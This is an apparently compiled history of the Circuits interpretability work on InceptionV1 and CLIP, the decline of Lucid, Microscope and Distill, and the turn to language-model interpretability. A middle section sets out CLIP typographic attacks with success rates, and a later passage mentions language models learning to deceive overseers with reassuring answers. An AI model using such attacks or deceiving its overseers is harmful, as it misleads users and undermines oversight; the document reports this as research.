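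The drawings also showed that the curve detectors are fragile, since changes in angle or curvature that a person could barely see sometimes changed the response by several standard deviations. They also showed that the family's ten neurons leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in the range of angles, although *Zoom In* had earlier said that the curve detectors span the full 360 degrees. Neurons that respond to curves at two different angles partly fill these gaps, as do the extra detectors in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*.

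The curve-detecting neurons also respond slightly to short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. The researchers suggested that this might help with detecting wheel spokes, clock markings or fur, or might be a side effect of an easy way to build a curve detector, but they did not favour any of these explanations.

### Building a curve from weights

The layer before mixed3b, called mixed3a, already has simpler curve detectors. These also respond weakly to a curve turned by 180 degrees, which the ones in mixed3b do not. The later neuron combines the earlier ones with the same kind of sum as the car neuron. For a curve detector with preferred angle θ, it is roughly:

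curve_θ(x, y) = max(0, b + Σ_φ Σ_(i,j) w_θφ(i, j) · early_φ(x+i, y+j) + terms for lines and other neurons)

Here early_φ is the simpler detector for angle φ, and w_θφ is a five-by-five grid of weights. When φ is close to θ, Olah and colleagues found large positive weights along an arc, with small or negative weights around it. These weights make the neuron respond to short pieces of curve at the points where a longer curve would pass. When φ is the opposite angle, the weights along the same arc are negative, so curves turned by 180 degrees reduce the total. This would help to remove the neuron's unwanted response to them.

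Someone who reads this method from the weights might be reading too much into them, so Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, tried to build curve detectors without any training. They set every weight by hand, following the method they believed the network used, and compared the result with InceptionV1's own curve neurons on artificial curves. The handmade neurons "approximate the natural ones" across a range of radii and angles. *Zoom In* had described the likeness in similar terms the year before. The match is close enough to show that the method works, but it is not exact.

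If the researchers had misunderstood how the weights produce a curve detector, their handmade version would probably have failed. The experiment cannot rule out that the original neurons also do something else. The real circuit has many smaller weights, and Olah and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know what these were for. A comparison on drawn curves also cannot show how the handmade neurons would respond to varied real photographs.

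The work provides very strong evidence that the ten neurons detect curves and good evidence of how they do it. The researchers had expected to spend a week on this family of neurons but spent months.

### The rest of early vision

Curve detectors are one family in a larger catalogue. Olah's group sorted all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into what *Distill* calls "neuron groups". The first layer mostly detects edges and contrasts of colour. Lines and tiny curves appear two layers later. By the fifth layer, mixed3b, there are detectors for circles, spirals, the boundaries of objects, eyes and crude heads.

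Some circuits in the catalogue are simple. One neuron in mixed3a detects the absence of colour, and almost all of its large weights are negative, so it computes roughly NOT (this colour OR that colour OR another). But the catalogue is uneven, because the researchers studied some neurons for weeks and many others for a few minutes. They also described some families as categories of convenience. The catalogue is a good map of early vision, but it gives much less evidence per neuron than the curve articles do.

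The group called the texture-boundary neurons high-low frequency detectors and described them in a separate article, *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, which identifies fifteen of them in mixed3a. Each responds to a fine, busy pattern on one side and a smooth one on the other, in a particular direction. This contrast is a useful sign of an object's edge, especially in a photograph with a blurred background. Nobody on the team had expected such a feature, which makes this family a counterexample to the possible criticism that researchers find only features they already know about, such as curves.

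The detectors also allowed a much harder test of universality. Some neuroscientists told Olah and colleagues that animals might have similar cells, and the group wrote that discovering such cells after an artificial network had predicted them would be extremely strong evidence. In March 2026 the Bernstein Network, an organisation for computational neuroscience, described newly discovered cells in the visual system of mice that partly match the detectors. Each cell responds to two neighbouring areas and prefers a different spatial frequency (how fine or coarse a pattern is) in each. But the cell responds to a texture in one area and requires a precise arrangement in the other, which is not part of the description of the InceptionV1 neurons.

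Both families consist of rotated copies of one detector, and so do their weights. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020) deals with this symmetry. In the notation used above for curves, if both angles increase by the same amount α, the grid of weights rotates by α too:

w_(θ+α)(φ+α) ≈ w_θφ rotated by α

This rule emerged during training; InceptionV1's designers did not build it in. It saves researchers a great deal of work, because once they understand how one curve detector uses its inputs, they only need to check that the same explanation holds for the other nine.

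### Patterns across whole layers

Even with such shortcuts, studying neurons one at a time reveals little about how a network is organised. In two of the last articles in the thread, researchers looked for larger structures.

Most layers of InceptionV1 split into four branches, which compute separately before the network joins their outputs. In *Branch Specialization* (2021), Voss and colleagues found that related neurons collect in the same branch. In mixed3b, all 30 of the curve-related features, including circles and spirals, are in a branch with 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. If each feature had an independent one-in-five chance of landing there, the probability that all 30 would do so is about 1 in 10²¹. In mixed3a, all nine neurons that separate black-and-white from colour are in a branch with 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. The same calculation, with a one-in-eight chance for each neuron,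 gives a probability of less than 1 in 100 million.

These numbers make the result look a little more surprising than it is, since the features are related and probably did not form independently. But chance is still not a serious explanation. The researchers suggested that a small early difference grows during training because the first part of a branch comes to produce what is useful to the second part, and the second part comes to use what the first produces.

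A more awkward possibility is that detecting curves requires a large window, since the branch in question uses five-by-five grids, the largest in the layer. Voss and colleagues reply that the five-by-five branch in mixed3a has the colour detectors and no curve detectors, while the one in mixed3b has the reverse, although the two layers contain fairly similar features. Window size alone can't account for that difference. They also found that, in networks whose first layers have no branches, colour neurons and black-and-white neurons still tended to connect to different neurons in the next layer. Branches may therefore expose a division that would form anyway.

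The researchers could not give similar counts for mixed4a because they had no full catalogue of it. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) later reported examples in mixed4a and the next four layers. Voss and colleagues say the original discovery was possible only because an early version of Microscope made it easy to browse a layer's neurons. This is the clearest case in the thread of the catalogue itself leading to a result.

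The other large pattern is a set of horizontal stripes in the weights of the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1 and several other classifiers. Schubert found it by accident and took it for a bug. Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) investigated the cause in *Weight Banding* by retraining networks with one change at a time. When they turned all the training images on their side, the stripes became vertical. The pattern therefore comes from the images, in which up and down differ more than left and right.

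The other important change was to pooling. Just before the final decision, these networks average each neuron's output over the whole image, which discards information about where anything was. When the researchers removed this step from a simplified network, the stripes disappeared. They concluded that the stripes preserve some information about vertical position before the averaging destroys it. The link between pooling and stripes held in most of the networks they tested, but this explanation is incomplete. Removing the averaging from VGG19 left its stripes in place, and averaging only from side to side in the simplified network moved the stripes to the previous layer.

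Petrov and colleagues said they did not know whether the stripes were good or bad for a network, so they could not turn the finding into advice. They also doubted that interpretability had yet produced any significant improvement in network design, and thought that such improvements would have drawn more researchers to the field.

### Neurons that recognise a name

InceptionV1 learned from photographs with fixed labels, while CLIP learned to match images with text from the internet and has much more abstract neurons. Goh and colleagues compared the two networks in a separate *Distill* article on CLIP in March 2021. Neuron 483 in InceptionV1 responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings or writing. In CLIP, neuron 244 of the second-to-last layer responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him and an image of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues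 called such neurons multimodal. In 2005, neuroscientists had discovered human brain cells that respond to a particular person, such as the actor Halle Berry, in a photograph, a drawing or a written name, and this discovery inspired the article.

CLIP has neurons of this kind for emotions, regions of the world, holidays, brands and a few famous people, although most people it can recognise have no neuron of their own. Goh and colleagues checked a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer and judged 76% (±12 percentage points) interpretable. Another 18% were polysemantic with understandable parts, and they could not interpret the remaining 6%. This is an encouraging result on a newer network, but the standard was lower than for curves, as the researchers judged each neuron from its feature visualizations, the photographs that excited it most and the words it responded to.

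Their own closer studies show why that can be misleading. They hand-labelled more than 400 images for a neuron that seemed to represent part of Africa. Its strongest responses were to flags, country names and other national symbols, but its medium responses, which are far more common, were mostly to people of African descent. A catalogue that displays only the images that produce the strongest responses would have hidden this more frequent behaviour. The strongest responses were less misleading for the Donald Trump neuron. After labelling about 650 images, they found that over 90% of those with the strongest responses had to do with Trump.

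Goh and colleagues also showed that a few neurons together can classify images. Their simple classifier used an average of only three CLIP neurons for each ImageNet label, and the correct label was among its top five predictions 56.4% of the time. That accuracy was poor for the time, but high for so few neurons. OpenAI also reported neurons that link concepts in troubling ways, including a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism and an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America.

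Because these neurons respond to written words, a written label can change how CLIP classifies an object. In a photograph that The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes, an apple with a handwritten note saying "iPod" becomes an iPod. Goh and colleagues called this a typographic attack. They measured it by printing a short text eight times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs:

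| Text added | Label the attack aimed for | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

The text altered only about 7% to 8% of the pixels. The classifier was right 74.2% of the time without the text. In one photograph of a chihuahua, the label "pizza" rose to 83.7% and "Chihuahua" fell from 17.5% to 1.5%.

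The attack is the most practical result from this period, and studying neurons contributed directly to it. The researchers found the "trash", "meow" and dollar-sign attacks by looking for neurons that responded to particular text. But they found "shark", "pizza" and "iPod" by trying short label names, which requires no knowledge of neurons. Goh and colleagues also credit Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with noticing that it was learning to read and with proposing the attacks. Someone could well have discovered the weakness without interpretability, though the neurons help explain it.

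The result is weaker evidence about what CLIP recognises than the word "attack" implies. A classifier that must choose one label cannot output "an apple with a note on it", so the wrong label does not prove that CLIP failed to detect the apple.

Goh and colleagues had trouble getting feature visualization to work on the largest CLIP models and did not know why. They also found polysemantic neurons whose meanings seemed connected, such as one for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. These apparent connections don't quite fit the idea that a network packs unrelated features into one neuron to save space, but the researchers left open whether they were coincidences.

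### How much of InceptionV1 remained unexplained

The Circuits thread set out to explain roughly 10,000 neurons. Its published catalogue covers 1,056 of them, all in the first five layers. Detailed articles describe the behaviour of 25 neurons (the ten curve detectors and the fifteen high-low frequency detectors), or about 0.25% of the network. In the later layers, where the network recognises animals and objects, the thread's articles explain selected examples, such as those for cars and dog heads.

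Twenty-five is a harsh count, because understanding does not always take months. *Curve Detectors* argues that a quick look at a family's visualizations and dataset examples usually reveals its main function, and that the researchers understood the basics of the curve neurons at first glance. But the detailed method could not have covered the network at the pace of the curve work. Even at ten neurons a month, one person would need more than 80 years to study 10,000. Progress would therefore have been slow even with a stable team, and the team changed before the thread ended. Olah left OpenAI in December 2020, and *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, published that month, no longer lists OpenAI as Schubert's affiliation.

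Several promised articles never appeared. The curve series was to have three parts, covering the neurons' behaviour, their circuits and a comparison between models, but only the first two came out. The missing comparison is the most serious loss, because it would have tested universality. Olah and colleagues had also promised to test their explanation of the dog-head circuit by editing its weights. That would have shown whether the method works as well on a complicated feature deep in the network as it does on curves. No similar overview of the later layers followed the one on early vision.

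The original Circuits thread ran from March 2020 to April 2021, according to Transformer Circuits Thread, the later series on language models. Its last article, *Weight Banding*, came out on 8 April 2021, three days after the article on branches. The original thread's front page in *Distill* still includes the words "expect more articles on this topic".

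## When and how did the tools and their journal lapse?

The last release of Lucid, the last documented addition to Microscope and the last Circuits article all came within five weeks in the spring of 2021, and *Distill* paused that summer. Lucid's notebooks broke in the second half of 2022, after Google changed Colab, the service that ran them. Most of the dates for Lucid come from Snyk's *lucid*, a page from a security company that tracks open-source packages; Ecosyste.ms' *tensorflow/lucid*, an entry in an index of open-source projects; and Google's *Release notes* for Colab.

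| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 January 2018 | Google creates Lucid's code repository |
| 4 March 2021 | OpenAI announces the addition of CLIP to Microscope |
| 19 March 2021 | Lucid's last release, version 0.3.10 |
| 8 April 2021 | Last article in the Circuits thread |
| 2 July 2021 | *Distill* announces its hiatus |
| 11 August 2022 | Google removes TensorFlow 1, which Lucid needs, from Colab |
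| 6 December 2022 | Google moves Colab to Python 3.8 |
| 6 February 2023 | Last change to Lucid's repository |
| By 16 January 2025 | Google has archived the repository |

### Lucid after its last release

Lucid had 17 versions and 40 contributors, by Snyk's count. The latest version on PyPI, the index from which Python programmers normally install packages, is still *lucid 0.3.10*, from March 2021.

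The February 2023 change may not have touched the main code, because GitHub updates that date when someone uploads to any branch (a parallel copy of the code in the repository). Snyk lists the last commit (a recorded change to the code) as the same age in years as the last release, which would date it to about 2021. Either way, users who installed Lucid the normal way got nothing new after March 2021.

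Google archived the repository between February 2023 and mid-January 2025. Archiving makes a repository read-only, so anyone can still copy the code but nobody can report a fault or propose a fix there. Ecosyste.ms counts 85 open issues, which includes proposed changes to the code because GitHub counts those as issues. Snyk lists them separately, as 76 issues and nine proposed changes.

Lucid's users had little claim to better maintenance. Besides the notice about volunteers, the *Lucid* README had a disclaimer that the library was not an official Google product. OpenAI staff also helped to maintain Lucid, according to the company's announcement of Microscope. Olah had left OpenAI three months before the last release.

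### Why notebooks with "no setup" stopped working

A notebook is a document that mixes explanation with code. When a reader ran one of Lucid's notebooks in Colab, the code ran on one of Google's computers, which already had Python and many libraries installed. The reader needed only a browser, so Lucid's developers could promise "no setup". The drawback was that Google could change the installed software while the notebook stayed the same.

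The most important library was TensorFlow, Google's system for building and running neural networks. A TensorFlow 1 program normally describes a whole calculation before running it. TensorFlow 2, released in 2019, runs each operation immediately by default, and Google moved or removed many of the old commands. Lucid's developers had written it for TensorFlow 1 and stated in the README that they were not supporting TensorFlow 2.

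Most Python packages declare which other packages they need, and the installer fetches suitable versions. Lucid's developers deliberately left TensorFlow off the list because it came in two packages, one for computers with a graphics processor and one for those without, and naming either could cause a conflict with a copy the user already had. They recommended using whatever TensorFlow was already installed. Lucid's tutorial notebook installs a fixed version of Lucid, 0.2.3, and then follows this advice by importing whichever TensorFlow Colab supplies. This was sensible in 2018, when Colab could only have supplied TensorFlow 1, but the notebook had no instruction to fetch the right version once Colab's default changed.

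When Google made TensorFlow 2 the default, Lucid's developers had an easy answer. Colab still kept a copy of the old version, and users could switch to it by adding one line before the import:

`%tensorflow_version 1.x`

From then on the notebooks needed one extra line of setup. According to its release notes, Google removed the old copy of TensorFlow from Colab on 11 August 2022. The extra line then stopped working, as a reply explains in *How to run old version tensorflow notebook on Google colab*, a thread on Google's developer forum. Another reply suggests installing TensorFlow 1.15 by hand.

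That workaround also failed before the end of the year. *installing tensorflow 1 x on google colab december 2022* describes an installation command that had previously "worked perfectly" but now returned an error. The installer could find versions of TensorFlow from 2.2.0 to 2.11.0, but not 1.15. The command failed because Google had moved Colab to Python 3.8 on 6 December, and no build of TensorFlow 1 exists for Python 3.8 or later. Google kept the previous setup available as a fallback only until the middle of the month.

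Snyk lists Lucid's final release as compatible only with Python 3.7, so by the end of 2022 Colab's standard setup suited neither that release nor the TensorFlow version it needed. Google had moved Colab to Python 3.12 by August 2025, which widened the gap.

Lucid could still be used after this. A user could install Python 3.7 and TensorFlow 1 on a local computer and run the downloaded notebooks there, and some people managed to downgrade Python inside Colab. Both workarounds required knowing which old versions to look for and how to make them work together. Olah's group had built the notebooks for people who wanted to try the method before learning any of that, but after 2022 those people would have received an error message when they pressed the button.

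### Microscope's last documented addition

Microscope was less exposed to changes in TensorFlow, because its pictures were already finished. Only an extension of the catalogue required working tools.

Microscope's catalogue grew from eight or nine networks at its launch to at least 13. The latest documented addition is CLIP RN50x4, an enlarged version of a common design, ResNet-50. OpenAI announced the addition on 4 March 2021, when it also released the weights of a second CLIP model, RN101, and invited other researchers to study both models.

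OpenAI also published some code for making the CLIP pictures. According to Ecosyste.ms' *openai/clip-featurevis*, that repository dates from 26 January 2021 and last changed on 21 March, 17 days after the article by Goh and colleagues appeared. The lack of changes since then is weak evidence of neglect, because the code was meant to reproduce some of the article's diagrams and its developers may have considered it finished. Four issues remained open in 2025.

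OpenAI intended Microscope to last. Its launch announcement has no notice that the site has closed, but that doesn't confirm that all its pages still load in late 2026. A catalogue can stay useful for years without additions, as long as someone pays to host it. If the pages disappeared, the links to individual neurons in the Circuits articles would break.

### The *Distill* hiatus

On 2 July 2021 *Distill* (2021) announced a one-year pause, which the editors warned "may be extended indefinitely". Olah and Cammarata, who had both written for the journal's Circuits thread, drafted the announcement with Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam.

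The editors were volunteers with other jobs, and several had burned out. On some early articles they had spent more than 50 hours improving the diagrams, writing and presentation, which they compared to writing a short article of their own. They had cut back over time, but every article still took considerable effort, and they admitted that they were no longer giving authors the quick, closely involved review they had wanted to offer.

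The editors also thought their role was awkward. An editor might spend weeks helping an author and then have to decide whether to reject the article. Some editors contributed so much that authors offered to make them co-authors, which would have been fair but would have created a conflict of interest. Critics already complained that *Distill* published too many articles by its own editors, and the journal had responded by holding back several that the editors believed were worth publishing. Few people were able and willing to do this kind of work, and many of them were already on the editorial team.

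The editors might have found these burdens easier to accept if the journal had been achieving its purpose. They had founded *Distill* on the theory that universities and employers give credit for journal papers, so a real journal would let researchers get credit for interactive articles too. After four years they no longer believed this. They now thought that open-minded institutions would take a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and that conservative ones would not be persuaded by *Distill*'s name. They had also come to think that the supply of articles was limited by the amount of work involved and the rare combination of scientific and design skill required, not by a shortage of places to publish. The editors gave no figures to support these impressions, but they had worked with authors directly, and their view about the work involved fits the 50 hours of help that some articles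 had needed.

*Distill*'s editors considered handing the journal to someone else but decided against it because they felt protective of its "weird and idiosyncratic vision". They recommended that authors publish on their own websites instead, using *Distill*'s free template.

The Circuits thread could have continued during the pause. The editors said that papers already under review would go ahead and that published threads could add articles. They did not cite interpretability or image models as a reason for the pause. The thread had already gone 12 weeks without a new article when the pause began, and no more came out.

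### Ports to newer software

Lucent, the most widely useful replacement for Lucid, appeared before Lucid needed replacing. It adapts Lucid to PyTorch, the main rival to TensorFlow, and so avoids the problem with TensorFlow versions. piwheels' *torch-lucent*, a page from an index of Python packages for the Raspberry Pi computer, dates Lucent's first release to 21 May 2020, ten months before Lucid's last.

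Lucent's developers had no connection with OpenAI or the people who wrote Lucid. They kept Lucid's structure and most of its commands, so the line of code that draws neuron 476 in mixed4a is almost the same in both libraries. They also recreated some of Lucid's notebooks, including the tutorial and those for style transfer and activation grids, which show how a network represents each part of a photograph.

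Lucent has nine versions listed on piwheels, the last from 1 May 2021, six weeks after Lucid's final release. The README still describes the software as "pre-alpha", meaning at an early stage of testing. Other people kept some of the work going, and according to the documentation, users should install a later copy of the code from a different developer's account. The documentation is unfinished. One answer breaks off at a "TODO", and the example with random disturbances turned off produces a plain grey square until the user changes the starting noise.

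The documentation loads PyTorch's standard version of InceptionV1, not the one Olah's group studied. The layers have different names, and the same neuron number does not identify the same detector in both versions, so someone who followed the documentation and looked for the car detector at number 447 could visualize the wrong neuron. Lucent does include a port of the original network, which the example in its README uses.

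*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* used Lucent for its feature visualizations in 2024, three years after the last release, with what the paper describes as small modifications to the port of InceptionV1. This is the best evidence that researchers could still do Circuits-style work after Lucid lapsed, if they were willing to edit the tool themselves.

Other developers stayed with TensorFlow. *Luna*, a package on GitHub, was built for TensorFlow 2 from the start by people who admired Lucid but had no affiliation with it. It offers feature visualization on newer models but doesn't repair Lucid's old notebooks. Its README describes it as "under active development", but that description is undated and may be years old.

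Because Colab dropped the command for switching to TensorFlow 1, one GitHub user created a fork of Lucid, a separate copy that its owner can change, and modified it to work with TensorFlow 2. This was possible partly because TensorFlow 2 keeps many old commands in a compatibility module. Of all the replacements, this fork comes closest to restoring the original. Its README lists Lucid's full range of notebooks, from the basic tutorial to activation atlases, and describes access to 27 vision models. It also repeats the old notice about volunteers, apparently copied from the original. The README describes the modification only in general terms, so it is unclear whether every listed notebook works with the modified library.

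An earlier attempt, a republished version of the Lucid package, drew almost no attention. Snyk's *lucid2* dates its latest release, 0.4.0, to 2 September 2020. It had one star on GitHub, compared with nearly 4,700 for the original. A newcomer searching for Lucid would have been much more likely to find the archived repository than any of its repaired copies.

### Rebuilt catalogues

In 2026 Akanksha Devkar, a developer interested in mechanistic interpretability, published a new catalogue of InceptionV1 on Hugging Face, a website where people share models and data. For each neuron, it shows one image made by feature visualization and the ten ImageNet photographs that activate the neuron most strongly. Each photograph appears whole and cropped to the area most responsible for the response. Devkar cautions that the images are evidence about a neuron, not a definitive label for it.

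The catalogue covers 5,804 neurons, according to Devkar's Hugging Face profile. This is the total for the outputs of the network's twelve main layers; Olah's group catalogued 1,056 neurons in the first five. The usual figure of about 10,000 includes units elsewhere in the network. The accompanying dataset has about 63,800 rows, which matches one generated image and ten photographs per neuron.

Devkar's site restores two of the three main kinds of evidence that Microscope offered for a neuron, but not the synthetic tuning curves, and covers one network instead of 13 or more. Devkar updated the data about a week after publishing it, which is normal for a new project and is little evidence of how long anyone will maintain it. The site shows that one person could rebuild a substantial part of Microscope in 2026, using a 12-year-old network.

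CLIP also has a rebuilt catalogue, Hugging Face's *CLIP Microscope ImageNet Dataset*, which covers 2,560 neurons in RN50x4, the version that OpenAI had added to Microscope. It provides up to 100 photographs for each neuron, along with pictures made with Lucid, and its creators designed it to supply a web application. Having many more photographs per neuron should make it easier to notice a second meaning, but they are all ones that activate the neuron most strongly, and OpenAI's researchers had found that such images could mislead. The catalogue does not include OpenAI's text feature visualizations for the same network. The preview on Hugging Face stops with an error, and the web address in the instructions still has "your-username" where the owner's name should be.

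## Why did the researchers turn to language models?

Olah and new colleagues at Anthropic turned to language models because the models were coming into wide use, kept surprising the people who made them, and had no equivalent of the Circuits thread. They published these reasons in December 2021, eight months before Google removed the software that Lucid's notebooks needed. Language models lacked much of what had made image models easy to study, and researchers later argued about whether the rest of the field should have followed.

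### The reasons they gave

Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, writes in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the founders made interpretability central to the company's direction and, "crucially", focused it on large language models, which learn from text to predict what comes next. Most of the dangers he lists come from such models. A model might learn to deceive people, or a user might trick it into explaining how to make a weapon. Testing a model by its answers is an unreliable way to detect deception, because a deceptive model can give reassuring ones. InceptionV1 only chooses a label from a fixed list, so a complete explanation of it would reduce these dangers only if the methods also worked on language models.

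Amodei was recalling a decision made four years earlier, and he was the head of a company that sells language models. He admits in the essay that personal experience has coloured his account of the history, and he also mentions plans to use interpretability for commercial advantage. The group's writing from the time is better evidence. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out that people were still discovering new abilities in large language models, including harmful ones, years after training. They hoped that reverse engineering could explain known safety problems, reveal unknown ones and perhaps anticipate problems in future models. They cited the Circuits thread as the earlier attempt on vision models and wrote that there was no comparable work on language models.

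*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* has 25 authors, but only one of them, Olah, was among the six people who wrote *Zoom In*. So the team changed along with the subject, and most of the people who started the language work were not leaving an image project.

Nanda, the second author, explained the appeal of the work in an interview on the podcast AXRP. It is fun, which Nanda said matters a lot, but the main hope is to be able to judge whether a particular system is safe. Nanda expects computer programs to reach or exceed human-level intelligence, and thinks it may be hard to distinguish a program that shares its makers' aims from one that has learned to deceive them.

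Nanda also warned that research explaining how language models work may help companies build stronger ones, and called this the most likely way for the work to do more harm than good. One paper on a new architecture had compared it with a mechanism that the Anthropic group discovered, and Nanda thought the discovery might have inspired the design. General findings about neural networks seemed safer to publish than findings about what goes wrong in the largest language models. By that standard, studying an old image classifier would have been safer, though also less useful.

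### What carried over from image models

The group still aimed to explain a network through its weights, but needed different techniques. A transformer, the design behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each. Every layer takes these lists as input and adds its own results to them. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream. Attention layers move information from one token to another. MLP layers, which alternate with attention layers, contain neurons much like those in InceptionV1.

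In InceptionV1, the car neuron's weights form a fixed grid, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. An attention layer has no such grid, because the text itself determines where each token gets its information. The layer consists of several independent units called heads, and a head's output for token i is:

output_i = W_O W_V Σ_j A_ij x_j

Here x_j is the list of numbers for token j, and A_ij is the share of attention that token i gives to token j. The matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head copies and how it writes the result. The model recalculates A for every text, but uses fixed weights to do it:

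A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x)

Researchers can therefore study separately which tokens a head attends to and what it copies from them. Both depend on weights they can read.

Elhage and colleagues began with the smallest models they could make. A transformer with no layers can use only the current token to predict the next one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With one attention layer, it can also use a single earlier token. With two, it can develop what they named induction heads, which find an earlier appearance of the current token and copy whatever followed it. If "Zoltan Pryce" has appeared once in a story, an induction head raises the probability of "Pryce" when "Zoltan" appears again.

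The language work soon produced a better result on universality than the vision work had. Nanda told AXRP that the group had found induction heads in every transformer it looked at, up to about 13 billion parameters (weights). The Circuits thread had reported curve detectors in only four image networks.

The neurons were much harder to interpret. Elhage and colleagues left the MLP layers out of most of their analysis, partly because they had made so little progress with them, and called this "a major weakness". Their models had at most two layers, with attention only, whereas GPT-3 has 96 layers and alternates attention with MLP layers. When the group looked at neurons in language models, a few had clear meanings, but Amodei describes the vast majority as an "incoherent pastiche" of unrelated words and concepts.

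Elhage and colleagues suggested that the residual stream, at least, would be crowded because so many neurons share it. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 25 such layers have written to the stream, so it carries results from 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions. Just as many neurons in the later half of the model read from it.

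According to Amodei, superposition "blocked progress for a while". The titles and dates in Anthropic's research index show how long. In June 2022 the team made more neurons understandable by changing the activation function, the step that turns a neuron's total input into its output. It published a study of superposition in toy models that September, but did not publish its first large set of features from a sparse autoencoder until October 2023, and those came from a one-layer model. By then the team had been working on language models for more than two years. Sparse autoencoders later produced over 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, though Amodei suspects that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

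### Tools for models too big for one computer

Lucid would have been little help with any of this, because gradient ascent depends on slight changes to the input, and text does not allow them. There is no word a hundredth of the way from "wheel" to "window". A program can adjust the numbers that represent the words, but the result may not correspond to readable text.

The models were also too big for researchers' usual methods. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the problem and Garçon, the tool they built to solve it. Researchers normally studied a small model in a notebook, using short functions called hooks to capture the values at some point inside the model. Anthropic's largest models did not fit on a single computer, so researchers had no obvious way to reach all their parts from a notebook.

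Garçon runs the model on a server, with one process per graphics processor, and lets a researcher connect to it from an ordinary notebook. The researcher writes a function called a probe and attaches it to a named point in the model, where it can read or replace the values. This lets a researcher set a neuron to zero and run the text again, which was not possible with Microscope's stored pictures.

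Probes run on the server because the data is too large to send back and forth. Anthropic's team still wanted dataset examples, which for a language model are the passages of text that make a neuron fire most strongly. Finding them can require running millions of passages through the model. A probe can keep a running list of the ten highest activations for each neuron and discard the rest. Returning all the activations to the notebook would be orders of magnitude slower.

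The team came to use Garçon for nearly all its interpretability work, and other teams at Anthropic adopted it too. It helped even with models small enough to run in a notebook, because a server could keep a popular model loaded, which shortened the "time to first plot". OpenAI had justified Microscope in much the same way.

However, outsiders could not use Garçon. It was only about 1,000 lines long, but it relied heavily on Anthropic's own model code and computing systems. Elhage and colleagues published a description, hoping other labs would build something similar, and offered to talk to anyone who tried.

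They did release the code for a second tool, Anthropic's *PySvelte*. It connects Python, which researchers use to run their models, to web technologies suited to interactive diagrams. Once a colleague with web skills had written a diagram, everyone else could call it from Python with a single line and publish the result as a web page with its own address. The included example shows attention patterns. The README has a warning in capitals that the library is "totally unsupported" and that many features need extra code from the user. Anthropic archived the repository on 23 December 2021, the day after the paper on transformer circuits came out.

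Lucid came with notebooks that a beginner could run. In 2021 Anthropic instead gave newcomers exercises, videos and a diagram library it had no plans to maintain. The researchers built what their own work required, and that work did not require maintaining a public toolkit.

### Catalogues for language models

Other people applied the idea behind Microscope to language models. Nanda's Neuroscope, DeepDecipher and Neuronpedia are websites where visitors can look up parts of a model without running it. They rely on text that activates a neuron or feature, since language models have no easy equivalent of the pictures made by gradient ascent.

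Neuronpedia was still growing in April 2026, when *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a viewer made with OpenAI. It displays a small transformer that OpenAI trained on Python code, with most of the weights set to zero so that each neuron has few connections. Visitors can move between neurons along these connections and read a label for each neuron. With this viewer, OpenAI returned to the catalogue format it had used for Microscope, but on Neuronpedia's website instead of its own.

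The new viewer required work specific to this network. Strongly negative values carry meaning in it, as strongly positive ones do, so the page has to show both. One neuron, for example, has its highest values on the keyword `for` and its lowest on the function `sorted`. The AI system that normally writes Neuronpedia's labels produced useless ones such as "snippets of code", so the developers had to write a version for Python. They also had to simplify the sample programs, which contained words the model had never learned. Lin and colleagues caution that the results are not yet fully validated.

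Neuronpedia also lets visitors run some experiments. After Amodei's essay, Anthropic released software for circuit tracing, which follows the features that lead a model to an answer. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates a feature for Dallas, then one for Texas, then one for Austin. Two Anthropic Fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, developed the library, and the organisation behind Neuronpedia connected it to the site. Anthropic wanted people outside the company to use and improve the tools, a clear change from its practice with Garçon. A year later Hanna was still adding functions to the library, and another group had extended the method to attention.

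### Vision still supplied the examples

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) asks how anyone could understand a network with millions of features, and hopes that the features will turn out to be organised. Most of the evidence for this comes from the Circuits thread, the earlier work on image models, which had ended two years before. Olah explains that superposition had made similar structures much harder to find in language models.

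The curve detectors, which are organised by angle, are an example of the kind of family Olah has in mind. Families in a language model might be organised by something more abstract. Olah's team had found neurons that seemed to represent a particular token in a particular language, and these could form a family that varies by token and language. The example is promising, but the team had done no work on language models as thorough as the work on curves.

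Olah also returns to *Branch Specialization* and finds its small experiment on networks without branches more encouraging than its main result. That experiment used only the weights to arrange neurons on a map, and related neurons ended up close together. Olah hopes the same approach could organise the features of a large model.

Superposition would scramble such a map, because a neuron shared by unrelated features has unrelated connections. Olah expected the organisation to reappear once researchers could separate the features, but described the essay as "extremely speculative".

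The essay is strong evidence that Olah did not leave image models for lack of new ideas. In 2023 they were still the best place to see what a successful explanation of a large network might look like. The group had moved from a subject where its methods worked fairly well to one it considered more important.

### Should the field have stayed with one kind of model?

Some researchers wanted to bring the newer methods back to images. In March 2024, Joseph and Nanda introduced Prisma, a library for studying vision transformers, in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*. They argued that leading AI systems now handled images and video as well as text, and that it was "crucial" for interpretability to keep up. The comments on the post turned into a debate about priorities.

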